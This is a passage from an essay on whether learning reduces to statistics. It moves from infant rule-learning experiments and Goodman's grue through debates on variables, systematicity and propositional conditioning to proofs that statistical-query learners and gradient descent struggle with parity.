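Their main evidence comes from Gerken's *Decisions, decisions* (2005), which reports how nine-month-olds respond when four strings fit two rules at once. One group heard AAB strings with varied endings ("leledi", "wiwije", "jijili" and "dedewe") for two minutes. Another heard AAB strings that all ended in "di" ("leledi", "wiwidi", "jijidi" and "dededi"). Half of each group heard ABA versions instead. Gerken then measured how long the infants listened to new strings with the familiar pattern and with the other one, such as "kokoba" (AAB) and "bakoba" (ABA).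 In a second experiment, a third group trained on the "di" strings heard test strings that also contained "di", such as "kokodi" and "podipo".

| Training strings | Test strings | Listening time, familiar pattern | Listening time, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied syllables in the B position | New syllables only | 13.5 s | 10.1 s |
| Always "di" in the B position | New syllables only | 10.7 s | 10.2 s |
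| Always "di" in the B position | New syllables and "di" | 9.3 s | 6.3 s |

The infants told the patterns apart in the first and third rows but not in the second. Gerken suggests that those in the second row had learned where "di" goes but hadn't made the broader generalisation. Bayes' rule gives a reason. The strings came from a set of 16, four of which end in "di". If the rule were AAB, each string would have a one in four chance of ending that way, so four such strings favour "AA and then di" over AAB by 256 to one. Strings with varied endings rule out the narrower rule.

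The evidence is only suggestive, because each row rests on 16 infants and the difference between the first two groups wasn't statistically reliable (p = 0.11). Endress (2013), in *Bayesian learning and the psychology of rule induction*, also proposes another explanation, in which learners pick up every regularity they notice and react to a string that breaks any of them. Infants trained on "di" might then have learned both rules. "Kokoba" and "bakoba" both lack "di", so both would sound wrong, while "kokodi" obeys both rules and "podipo" breaks both. In his reply, *Throwing out the Bayesian baby with the optimal bathwater*, Frank (2013) objects that Endress has to say which regularities infants can notice. The varied strings also fit the rule "ends in di, je, li or we", and nobody thinks that infants learned that. The objection is good, but it applies to any theory of the task, including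 Frank's own, which has to list the possible rules in advance.

Variation can also help people learn about particular items. Gerken cites a study by Rebecca Gómez in which 18-month-olds only noticed that the first element of a string predicted the third when the middle element came from a large pool of 24. Aslin and Newport report that adults learning an artificial language extended a category of words to new combinations if only an occasional combination was missing, but treated the gaps as real exceptions if the same combinations were persistently missing.

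Inference may not be the only reason why variation leads people to learn rules. Radulescu, Kotsolakou and colleagues (2021), in *Fast but Not Furious*, argue that people turn to rules when the input carries more information per second than they can encode item by item. In their earlier experiments, adults generalised a repetition pattern more readily as the variety of syllables increased, which both inference and limited encoding capacity predict. But playing the strings faster had a similar effect. Speed doesn't change how well a rule fits the strings, so weighing evidence alone wouldn't predict this effect, and limits on memory seem to matter as well.

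### Grue and the need for a bias

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that evidence alone doesn't determine how a learner should generalise. He used the example of "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

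The listening task also has a grue-like rule, such as "ABA today, ABB from tomorrow". Today it allows the same 56 strings as plain ABA. Each string heard today is equally probable under both rules, so no number of them can change the odds between the rules, and a learner can favour plain ABA only by giving it a higher prior probability.

Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the starting vocabulary. In ours, the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would need the date to define "green". Compression has the same difficulty, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two, so the choice matters less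 as data accumulate. It can still matter a lot to a learner with few examples. Each ABA string saves about 3.2 bits, so a language in which ABA took 100 extra bits to state would delay its discovery by more than thirty strings. If two rules agree on everything observed so far, more of the same data won't help the learner choose between them.

More generally, David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen cases if every possible problem counts equally. This is one of the no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning. For yes-or-no questions, that accuracy is 50%. For example, a teacher could label the 512 strings correct or incorrect in $2^{512}$ ways. After the learner has seen the labels of three strings, $2^{509}$ possible sets of labels remain, and "wo fe wo" is correct in exactly half of them. If all the sets are equally likely, the three labels give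 the learner no information about whether "wo fe wo" is correct.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, reply that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible ones. Random data almost never compress: at most one bit string in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. Real datasets compress well, and neural networks favour simple patterns. Even untrained language models with random weights tend to continue a sequence in a simple way. Networks designed for images also do well on tables of airline delays, which have no spatial structure. A general preference for simplicity may therefore work in many domains. This is a good answer to the argument, based on the theorems, that each kind of problem needs its own specialised learner. But the preference is still an inductive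 bias, and it works because real problems happen to have simple patterns.

### Does the view exclude anything?

If the prior has so much influence on what is learned, a theorist who is free to choose it can explain almost any result. An early collaborator of Aslin and Newport, writing in a volume edited by Rebuschat and Williams (2012), calls the idea of statistical learning "intuitively appealing and frustratingly vague", because it applies so easily that its limits are hard to find. Solomonoff's learner makes the problem worse, because its hypotheses include any pattern people might turn out to learn, as long as a computer could produce it. The claim that people infer computable patterns from data therefore does almost nothing, on its own, to narrow down which patterns they will learn.

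Endress makes this complaint about a model of infant rule learning by Michael Frank and Joshua Tenenbaum, and says that such models "can be fit to virtually any data". He also doubts that infants could do the calculations, which he estimates would involve up to 900 imaginary strings per second. Frank answers that people can judge the size of a set without going through its members.

Endress tested the model's assumption that learners prefer the more specific of two rules. Adults heard strings of speech syllables that fit two rules, "ABB" and the less specific "made of speech". They then chose whether AAB strings of new syllables or ABB strings of rhesus monkey calls were more like what they had heard. Most chose the syllables, which fit only the less specific rule. Frank replies that monkey calls are very striking, and that a Bayesian model can take account of both how noticeable and how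 specific a rule is. He compares Bayesian models to linear regression, which can be fitted to any dataset but still helps researchers find which factors matter.

That is a fair defence of Bayesian models as tools, but an experiment can't refute the Bayesian framework in general, just as it can't refute regression. It can refute a particular model whose basic operations, prior and sampling assumptions are fixed in advance. For example, the preference for specific rules predicts that people will generalise more narrowly after three examples than after one, and Frank cites studies of word learning in which both adults and children did. Yang and Piantadosi's learner can represent any computable language, yet it did poorly on the strings that contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order. Psychologists could test whether people do poorly on them too. A learner that can represent a pattern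 may also fail to find it, and there are proven limits on what a learner can find from averages over the data alone.

### Where priors come from

Another answer to the charge that theorists pick priors to fit the result is to have the learner acquire them from data. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, illustrate this with another of Goodman's examples. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each contains only black marbles or only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag and conclude that the rest of the marbles in it are black. One marble is enough because they have learned a general rule from the earlier bags, that all the marbles in a bag are the same colour.

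The model of Kemp and colleagues learns on both levels at once. It estimates the colours in each bag, and also a number $\alpha$, which is low if bags tend to be uniform and high if they tend to be mixed. If $\beta$ is the share of black marbles across the whole stack, then after one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is

$$\frac{1 + \alpha\beta}{1 + \alpha}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, this is about 0.95 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and about 0.55 when $\alpha$ is 10. One marble can therefore support a strong conclusion or almost none, depending on the other bags. Similarly, a listener could learn from earlier games that the rule usually concerns repetition, and would then need fewer strings to settle on ABA.

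General knowledge can be learned before the particular knowledge it guides. Tenenbaum and colleagues describe a model that learns which of 16 medical conditions cause which others. If the model treats every possible link alike, it needs data from about 1,000 patients to recover the network of causes perfectly. Another version can also learn that the conditions fall into two classes, diseases and symptoms, and that links run from diseases to symptoms. It finds this general pattern from 20 patients, before it identifies which disease causes which symptom, and has the network almost right after 80. It learns the general pattern first because every patient provides evidence about it, while only some provide evidence about any given link. Knowledge that appears early in childhood may therefore look innate when the child has learned it quickly.

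Each level still needs a prior from the level above, and the series has to end. Kemp and colleagues accept that the topmost prior must be given in advance, along with the way each level depends on the one above it. They hope to make that prior simple enough to be plausibly innate. Data therefore can't account for everything the learner ends up knowing, and the top level has to favour "green" over "grue" without evidence. This is compatible with the claim that all learning is statistical, since an innate prior isn't learned.

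For the ABA task, the top level must also be able to represent "the third is the same as the first". Experience with other games could make that hypothesis more probable, but Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis the learner can't form. Yang and Piantadosi supply variables and a test for equality from the start. Wu's (2025) model in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo* goes some way towards learning variables by grouping chunks into a variable when they appear in similar contexts. But a group formed from familiar chunks doesn't yet include "wo", and it doesn't require two positions to hold the same item. Tenenbaum and colleagues argue that even very abstract concepts, such as cause, may be learnable in principle. They leave open whether children learn them this way, and they see explaining how neural circuits could represent symbols at all as the biggest remaining obstacle.

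## The view that rules and beliefs need more than statistics

Bayesian learners get their variables from the people who build them. Gary Marcus, who led the infant study of ABA strings, argues that many neural networks start without variables and can't acquire them through training. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn object that associations lack the structure of thoughts. A group of psychologists argues that even fear conditioning in people depends on beliefs. The philosopher Karl Popper went further and denied that anyone learns from repetition.

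### Variables

Many networks of the 1980s and 1990s had a separate input unit for each word or syllable. Suppose such a network learns to predict the third syllable of ABA strings, and "wo" isn't in any of them. The unit for "wo" then stays at zero throughout training. Backpropagation changes the weight from input unit $i$ to a later unit $j$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\delta_j\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\delta_j$ is the error signal that reaches unit $j$, and $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$. If the activation is zero, so is the change, however large the error. When "wo" finally turns up in a test, the weights leading from it still have their random starting values.

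A similar problem arises at the output, where the weights into each unit change according to that unit's own error. "Wo" is never the right answer in training, so the network learns only to keep the output unit for "wo" switched off, and its success with "ga" and "li" doesn't carry over. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, concludes that these networks can't extend a universal rule beyond their "training space", which contains any item whose features all appeared in training, even in other combinations. He argues that people do extend such rules, so their learning must involve operations on variables. The Hebbian rule has the same limitation, because it also multiplies by the activation of the input unit.

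Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, illustrates this with strings of four digits. The examples pair 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 each with itself. People asked what goes with 1111 answer 1111, but a network trained only on strings ending in 0 generally outputs 1110. Marcus regards the network's output as statistically correct, because the probability of a final 1 in the examples is exactly zero, but it isn't how people generalise.

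Training on the missing digit in another task doesn't help either. Marcus trained another network on two tasks, inverting and copying, with an extra input unit indicating which to perform. For inverting, which turns each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1, he used all 16 four-digit strings, but for copying he used only those that ended in 0. The network still couldn't copy 1111. He got the same result with a network that predicts the next word. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", it failed to complete "a blicket is a", even when it had already been trained on "the bee sniffs the blicket".

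These results concern what the networks learn. The networks could represent the rule if someone set their weights by hand, and some networks almost inevitably learn it. If a single input unit represents a number by its level of activity, and one connection joins it to the output, training on 2, 4, 6 and 8 can bring the connection's weight to 1. The network will then copy 7 too. But Marcus argues that this unit is a variable, so the network implements the rule and doesn't show that a mind could do without rules. Such a simple network also couldn't learn a phone book, in which no rule connects the names with the numbers.

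The best reply to Marcus is that the training space depends on how the network encodes its input. If the network represents "wo" by a consonant and a vowel, and the training strings contained both sounds in other syllables, then "wo" involves no new units. This removes the reason to think the network can't learn the rule, though it doesn't guarantee that it will. A designer can also make the network use the same weights for every syllable, so that training on "ga" changes its response to "wo". *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* was explicitly about one class of networks, and later work, including *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021), has used proofs and tests to examine how much generalization depends on encoding and training.

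The reply defeats the argument as a claim about all networks. But using the same weights for every syllable builds in the assumption that all syllables obey the same rule, which is much of what Marcus wanted. Marcus also accepts that people don't always generalise so freely. In one experiment, volunteers pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. The volunteers adjusted their aim most at those locations, and the adjustment shrank with distance. Separate weights may be a good model of that kind of learning.

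### The structure of thoughts

Someone who associates birds with flying tends to think of flying after thinking of birds. But this isn't the same as thinking that birds fly, which is a claim about birds that can be true or false. According to Mandelbaum and Millière in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant gave the first major discussion of this problem in the 1780s, and others have restated it since, including Fodor in a 2003 book. An association is a causal relation between two mental representations, while predication, or saying something about something, is a relation between what the representations are about. Strengthening an association makes one idea more likely to follow the other, but it never turns the two into a claim. If people think that birds fly, and association adds no structure of its own, then their minds must contain more than associations.

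Fodor and Pylyshyn make a related argument from what they call systematicity. Anyone who can think that Audrey wronged Max can also think that Max wronged Audrey. This is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. A chain of associations between Audrey, wronging and Max has the right parts but doesn't show who wronged whom.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compare two machines that can infer A from "A and B". A conventional computer writes "A & B" on a tape, then writes "A" by following a general rule for expressions of the form "P & Q". In a simple network, one unit stands for "A and B" and excites another that stands for A. The first unit's label contains an "A", but the unit itself doesn't, and it would work the same way under any other label. The computer can use the same rule to get "C" from "C & D", but the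 network would need another connection.

Adding units for people in particular roles still leaves some combinations of beliefs ambiguous. If someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active units are John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient. The same units would be active if they believed that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. A unit for each complete combination would remove the ambiguity, but Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the network would need roughly as many of these units as there are sentences. With 100 people and 20 verbs, it would need 220 units for the roles and verbs, but 198,000 for all the combinations of a verb with two different people.

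In 1990, the psychologist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product, a solution that needs fewer units. It represents a role and the person who fills it as two lists of numbers, and multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. In Marcus's example, John is 110 and the agent role is 011, which gives a grid of nine numbers. John in any other role gives a different grid. The same units represent every combination. For 128 people and four roles, Marcus counts 23 units, compared with 512 if each combination had its own unit.

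So a network can represent who did what to whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly say that it does this by implementing symbols, and Marcus adds that the network would need further machinery to apply a rule to them. But then Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument no longer distinguishes networks from minds with symbols. It distinguishes only bare associations from structured thoughts. Some of their critics question systematicity itself. Jesse Prinz and Andy Clark wrote in 2002 that "concepts do not compose most of the time", which is hard to believe of thoughts as simple as those about Audrey and Max. A more promising reply is that systematicity can be learned. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni supported this in 2023 by training a network to interpret new combinations of familiar words.

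### Beliefs and instructions

Psychologists had usually assumed that conditioning, at least, consisted of forming links. Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009), in *The propositional nature of human associative learning*, argue that in people it depends on beliefs. On their account, a person starts to fear a tone only after forming a belief such as "the tone predicts the shock". They accept that unconscious processes of perception and memory contribute to learning, but deny that a separate mechanism forms links automatically.

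Unlike an associative link, a belief can specify how two things are related. De Houwer and Hughes (2015), in *Associative Learning as Higher Order Cognition*, give the example of a substance in the blood that is more common in people with cancer. If it causes the cancer, filtering it out might help, but if the cancer produces it, filtering would be pointless. Contingency doesn't show which is the cause. Suppose 80 of 100 people with cancer have the substance, as do 20 of 100 without. Then $\Delta P$ is 0.6 both for predicting cancer from the substance and for predicting the substance from cancer.

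The most direct evidence comes from experiments with instructions. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1937 study in which Cook and Harris told people that a shock would follow a signal. Their skin conductance then rose at the signal, although they had never experienced the two together. In a 1970 study by Colgan, people who already reacted to a signal lost most of the reaction when they heard that no more shocks would follow. By contrast, under the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.3, an association of strength 0.83 would need six trials without a shock to fall below 0.1.

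Mandelbaum and Millière explain that, by definition, only further experience can change an association, either by presenting the cue without its usual outcome or by pairing it with something of the opposite emotional value. Giving someone reasons has no effect, a point John Locke made in the seventeenth century. So if being told something removes a fear at once, the fear probably didn't depend on an association alone. Other learned reactions persist despite new information. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk may feel sick at the smell of it for a long time, even after finding out that the fish was poisoned and that lutefisk itself wasn't to blame.

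People's beliefs also affect blocking. If food A causes an allergic reaction, and A and X together cause the same reaction, X apparently adds nothing. This reasoning works only if A and X are possible causes whose effects would add up. Waldmann and Holyoak found less blocking when they told volunteers that the cues were possible effects, such as substances that a disease produces in the blood, though another group found conflicting results. Beckers and colleagues kept the causal story but first showed people two other cues that had no greater effect together than either had alone, and blocking was then much weaker. Since those cues have their own associations, the Rescorla–Wagner rule does not explain why they should affect learning about A and X. Similar training also weakened blocking in rats.

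An associationist can say that the instruction also works through associations. The words "signal" and "shock" bring the two ideas to mind together, which might link them without any actual shocks. But "The signal will no longer be followed by a shock" also brings both ideas to mind, and it reduces fear. The associationist could treat "no longer" as a learned inhibitor, but that wouldn't account for the difference between "the tone will bring a shock and the light won't" and "the light will bring a shock and the tone won't", which contain the same words. To explain that difference, the theory needs the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn said it lacked.

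McLaren and colleagues more plausibly propose that people form both beliefs and associations. The effects of instructions show that beliefs can control a reaction, but not that they always do. The Perruchet effect, in which the body reacts more to a shock signal as people expect the shock less, suggests that they don't always. A purely belief-based account is also much harder to test than the Rescorla–Wagner rule, because it is difficult to find a result that would count against it. De Houwer and Hughes say that rational behaviour supports the account, but that irrational behaviour doesn't refute it, because people may automatically recall beliefs they no longer hold.

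The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *A one-system theory that is not propositional* (2009), a commentary on the original article, argues that reasoning with propositions needs some basis, which a system of links could plausibly provide. Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond, in *Link-based learning theory creates more problems than it solves*, reply that people who believe in two systems should specify them clearly enough to test. But De Houwer and Hughes later accepted that an associative model could count as propositional if it encoded how events are related. So whether people learn through links is partly a question of the level of description. An explanation of Colgan's result would still have to include what the volunteers understood.

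### Conjecture

Popper rejected the view, shared by associationists and many of their critics, that people learn general truths from repeated experience. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he argued that events are repetitions only for someone who already treats them as alike. He described puppies that sniffed a lighted cigarette once and ran away. A few days later they fled, sneezing, from a rolled piece of white paper. They had only one experience to learn from, and it couldn't have taught them that the paper was similar to a cigarette.

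Popper concluded that expectations come first. People guess, and experience then exposes some of the wrong guesses. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove. In the listening task, someone might guess after a single string that the first and last syllables must match. They would give up that guess on learning that "wo fe fe" was also correct, however many ABA strings they had heard before.

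The physicist David Deutsch defends a similar view. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he recalls seeing thousands of times that the year on a calendar began with "19". He wasn't surprised when it changed to "20", and he expected about 17,000 years to pass before a year began with "19" again, an interval nobody has ever experienced. His expectation was right because he knew how people number years, and he holds that explanations of this kind come from conjecture and criticism.

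The calendar is a good counterexample to extrapolating from how often "19" has appeared, but a Bayesian learner can instead consider the hypothesis that the number goes up by one each year. This hypothesis predicts all four digits, and a learner who had seen other counters roll over would prefer it to "always begins with 19". Bayes' rule can also represent Popper's refutations. If something happens that a hypothesis rules out, the hypothesis has a likelihood of zero, and so its new probability is zero too.

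Popper also objected to this use of probability because bold theories say more about the world and so are less likely to be true. If every string is ABA, then every string is a triple of syllables, so "all are ABA" can never be more probable than "all are triples". Someone looking for the most probable claim would always choose the vaguest. Bayesians can reply that they are comparing different hypotheses, that the speaker picks freely from all triples or that the speaker picks only from the ABA strings. These can't both be true, and each ABA string favours the second, bolder hypothesis because it was at greater risk of being refuted, which Popper also admired in a theory.

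None of this explains where hypotheses come from. Popper and Deutsch are right on this point, since Bayes' rule is only a way to weigh hypotheses that already exist. Yet the most explicit statistical learners work much as Popper recommended, by guessing and then testing the guess. Yang and Piantadosi's program makes random changes to a candidate rule and tends to keep those that improve its balance of simplicity and fit to the examples. Unlike Popper's scientist, the program can build guesses only from basic operations that its designers fixed. It also treats a good fit as support for a rule, whereas Popper thought that a theory could survive tests but never gain support from them.

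### Which version of the claim is in trouble

Marcus argues that if people can apply the ABA pattern to completely new syllables, they can't be learning just by adjusting separate weights for each syllable. The narrow reading would then be false of them. The broad reading allows a learner to track relations as well as syllables, so Marcus's argument doesn't refute it. But its defenders still have to explain how the learner comes to represent "same as". If that ability is innate, the claim about learning can still be true, but much less of the mind then comes from learning.

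The arguments about birds and about Audrey and Max concern what learning produces. They count against the associationist form of the narrow reading, which holds that learning adds no structure to the things it links. But a statistical process could still have produced a structured belief, as with the child who expects dinner when daddy comes home.

Instructions are also a problem for the narrow reading, because Cook and Harris's volunteers learned to expect a shock from instructions alone, with no pairings to record. On the broad reading, the instruction can be evidence. Suppose a volunteer thinks there is one chance in ten of a shock, and that an experimenter is 100 times as likely to announce a shock when one is coming as when none is. The announcement raises the probability to about 92%. This explains why the volunteer believes the experimenter, but it assumes that the volunteer understands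 the announcement.

Popper's argument is the only one that applies directly to the broad reading. If learners have to invent their hypotheses, then learning isn't entirely the extraction of regularities from data. A defender could count only the choice between hypotheses as learning, but this would exclude coming up with them, which is often the hardest part. It would be better to include invention and admit that learning depends on more than the data. Learning could still be a process of random variation and statistical selection, as in Yang and Piantadosi's program, and Popper didn't prove that people need anything more.

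## What can be proved about learning from statistics alone

The disagreements so far are hard to settle partly because "statistical" can cover almost any way of learning from data. In the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Kearns gave the word one exact definition, in which a learner receives only approximate averages over the data. He proved that no such learner can feasibly find certain simple patterns, even though another method finds them quickly from a small number of examples. Researchers have also proved that even knowing exactly how often things occur together usually doesn't settle what causes what.

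### Learning from averages

In Kearns's model, a learner tries to discover a rule that gives every example a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect", but it never sees the examples. Instead it makes statistical queries, each of which asks how common some property is among labelled examples. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, give the example of asking how likely a random example is to have a positive label and a 1 as its first bit. The learner also sets a tolerance, $\tau$, and receives an answer that may be wrong by up to that amount:

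$$\big|\,\text{answer} - P\big[Q(x, c(x))\big]\,\big| \le \tau$$

Here $x$ is a random example, $c(x)$ is its label and $Q$ is the property. The learner can choose each query based on earlier answers. Anyone with roughly $1/\tau^2$ real examples, or about 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01, could answer a query reliably by counting.

Kearns wanted to design methods that tolerate mislabelled data, as Reyzin (2020) explains in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*. If one label in ten is wrong at random, every correlation with the label shrinks to 80% of its true size, so a learner can correct for the shrinkage if the error rate is known. The model also applies to many learning algorithms, which researchers can restate as sequences of queries.

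A query learner can do everything that contingency learning requires, including estimating $\Delta P$ and transitional probabilities from the answers to a few queries. It can also go beyond the narrow reading, because the property it asks about can be anything a computer can check quickly, including a relation between items. In the listening task, the learner could ask how often a string is correct and has the same syllable at both ends, and the answer would distinguish ABA from ABB. (Marcus's networks had trouble with "wo" because of how they encoded new items, which is a separate problem.) If query learners cannot learn a pattern, it must be hard for some reason other than being a relation between items.

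### A pattern that averages miss

The standard example is parity. Each example is a string of bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of certain hidden bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner knows that the rule is of this kind but doesn't know which bits count. Suppose the strings have three bits, and the hidden bits are the first and third:

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
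|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the four strings that begin with 1 have the label 1, and so do two of the four that begin with 0. The contingency between the first bit and the label is therefore zero, and the same is true of the second bit and of the third. The first two bits together don't predict the label either, since each of their four combinations occurs equally often with both labels. Only the first and third bits together predict the label, and they predict it perfectly.

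A learner who treats the examples as equations needs just three of them. Let $c_1$ be 1 if the first bit counts and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for $c_2$ and $c_3$. The rule is then

$$\text{label} = c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + c_3x_3 \pmod 2$$

where "mod 2" means that 1 + 1 = 0. The string 100 has the label 1, so $c_1$ is 1. The string 010 has the label 0, so $c_2$ is 0, and 001 has the label 1, so $c_3$ is 1. Less convenient examples work too. If 110 has the label 1 and 111 has the label 0, adding the two equations cancels the first two bits and leaves $c_3 = 1$. This way of solving simultaneous equations is Gaussian elimination. Strings of 100 bits allow $2^{100}$ parity rules, or about $10^{30}$, but slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to single out the right one, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

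Statistical queries are hopeless for the same task. Kearns proved this first, and Avrim Blum and others proved a general bound in 1994. In the form Reyzin gives, a learner that wants to do noticeably better than guessing on strings of $n$ bits must make at least

$$\frac{2^n\tau^2 - 1}{2}$$

queries. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about $6 \times 10^{23}$. A finer tolerance reduces the number, but even with answers accurate to one part in ten billion, the learner would need about six billion queries, and answering each one by counting would take around $10^{20}$ examples. As the strings get longer, either the number of queries or the precision of the answers has to grow exponentially.

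The reason is that any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings. In the three-bit case, a learner that guesses "the first bit" is right about one of the two hidden bits, but its predictions are still correct only half the time. The same is true if it guesses all three bits. The learner therefore can't tell from its accuracy whether a wrong guess is close to the true rule.

A cleverly designed query could test many rules at once, but only weakly. Apart from a part that doesn't depend on the rule, the answer to a query is a correlation between the labels and some function $h$ that the learner has chosen. If $\chi_S$ is the parity rule for a set of bits $S$, written with 1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1, then

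$$\sum_S \langle h, \chi_S\rangle^2 \le 1$$

where the angle brackets stand for the correlation and the sum runs over all $2^n$ rules. At most $1/\tau^2$ rules can therefore have a correlation of $\tau$ or more with $h$. Under every other rule, the learner may receive the same answer as it would if the labels were coin tosses. With a tolerance of 0.001, such an answer eliminates at most a million candidates out of $10^{30}$.

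The difficulty would disappear if the learner could get exact statistics. It could ask what share of all examples consist of a 1 followed by 99 zeros and have the label 1. The answer is $2^{-100}$ if the first bit counts and zero if it doesn't, so a hundred exact answers of this kind would reveal the whole rule. But each answer would in effect give the label of a single string. Gaussian elimination needs the labels of individual strings, and approximate averages lose them.

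### What this means for gradient descent

Training a neural network can amount to making a series of statistical queries. If each step of gradient descent uses the average loss over many examples, the direction of the step is also an average, and noise or rounding acts as the tolerance. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain that networks are usually thought to fail on large parities because the average gradient is almost the same whichever parity is correct, and so provides almost no information about which one to learn.

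They also identify two weaknesses in that account. The theorem allows the errors in the answers to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas the noise in training is random. It also guarantees only that each method will fail on some parity rule, perhaps a different one for each method, while in practice networks fail even on the most obvious rule, the one that counts every bit. Shoshani and Shamir remove both weaknesses for networks with a single layer of intermediate units, standard random starting weights and random noise at each step. If $k$ bits count, such a network needs only $k + 1$ intermediate units to compute the parity exactly. Yet they prove that, after training, its output will almost certainly have an exponentially small correlation with the labels, unless the number of steps or another setting is exponentially large in $k$. This is because the gradients are so small that the weights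 mostly drift at random. Their proof uses a particularly simple loss function.

Small parities are easier to learn. There are only 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30, so a query learner could test every rule. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, where the parity of two, three or four bits determined the label. For every kind of network, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates they tried. The number of steps grew roughly as the theory of statistical queries predicts, with the length of the string raised to a power proportional to the number of relevant bits. This is still slow, since 15 labels carry enough information in principle to identify one rule out of 27,405.

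Accuracy hardly improved for most of the training and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the network found the answer by chance. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of their networks did in a million runs. The time a network took also depended mostly on its starting weights and much less on which examples it received. According to their analysis, the average gradient differs slightly between the relevant bits and the rest, and training gradually amplifies this difference long before accuracy improves.

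But gradient descent isn't always limited to averages. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that a network trained on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. This holds even with moderate noise, whereas training on large enough batches fails under the same conditions. A step based on a single example can preserve details that averaging over a batch would obscure.

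The proof depends on very unusual starting weights that make the network work like a computer, so that training carries out the steps of another algorithm. For the network to learn parity this way, someone would first have to build in a method such as Gaussian elimination. Shoshani and Shamir reasonably describe such networks as "sufficiently contrived". A network trained by gradient descent is therefore not necessarily limited to learning from averages, but the proof gives little reason to expect that an ordinary network with random starting weights will learn large parities.

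### Learning parity in steps

A much smaller amount of help can also make parity learnable. Suppose the label is the parity of eight hidden bits out of 100. There are about 186 billion sets of eight, and any wrong set predicts the label correctly only half the time. Now suppose a teacher also provides the parity of the first two hidden bits, then of the first three, and so on up to all eight. The learner can find the first two by checking all 4,950 pairs of bits against the first intermediate label. It can then find each remaining bit by combining the previous parity with each unused bit in turn, which takes fewer than 100 checks per bit. The whole search takes at most 5,523 checks, each of which is an ordinary statistical query.

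Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a result of this kind for a one-layer transformer, a simple version of the type of network used in large language models. When training uses only the final labels, any gradient method of limited precision needs very many steps. If the network is also trained on the intermediate parities, and is given the correct result of each step before attempting the next, it can learn the rule in one update. If it has to continue from its own intermediate results, which may be wrong, it can still learn efficiently if it uses additional data to check them.

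The learning is just as statistical as before, but the data now contain contingencies that are simple enough to find. The theorem about parity therefore applies only when the learner sees questions and answers without the intermediate steps.

### What the parity theorem refutes

Parity is a counterexample to the claim that approximate averages are enough to learn whatever an efficient method can learn from examples. That claim is already more generous than the narrow reading, since the averages can be about relations as well as particular items. But the theorem concerns possible learners, and it doesn't show that people or animals ever learn a rule that averages would miss. It also concerns one special family of rules, unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over every possible problem. Reyzin points out that some more familiar kinds of rule can contain parities, including those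 applied by reading a string one symbol at a time and keeping track of a limited number of states. Query learners can't learn all of these rules efficiently either, but nobody knows another kind of efficient method that can, so these rules don't show that other methods do better.

The advantage of solving equations also depends heavily on clean data, because adding equations adds up their errors. With 100 bits, predicting a new label by elimination typically means adding about 50 old ones. If one label in twenty is wrong, that sum is correct only about 50.3% of the time. Blum and colleagues found a partial solution, which collects many more examples than it strictly needs and searches for small groups whose strings add up to a 1 followed by zeros. The sum of the labels in each group gives a noisy estimate of whether the first bit counts, and repeating this many times makes the answer reliable.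 The method is only slightly faster than trying every rule. Still, from noisy data, it can efficiently learn some parity rules that no efficient query learner can find, though Reyzin calls this set of rules "admittedly artificial".

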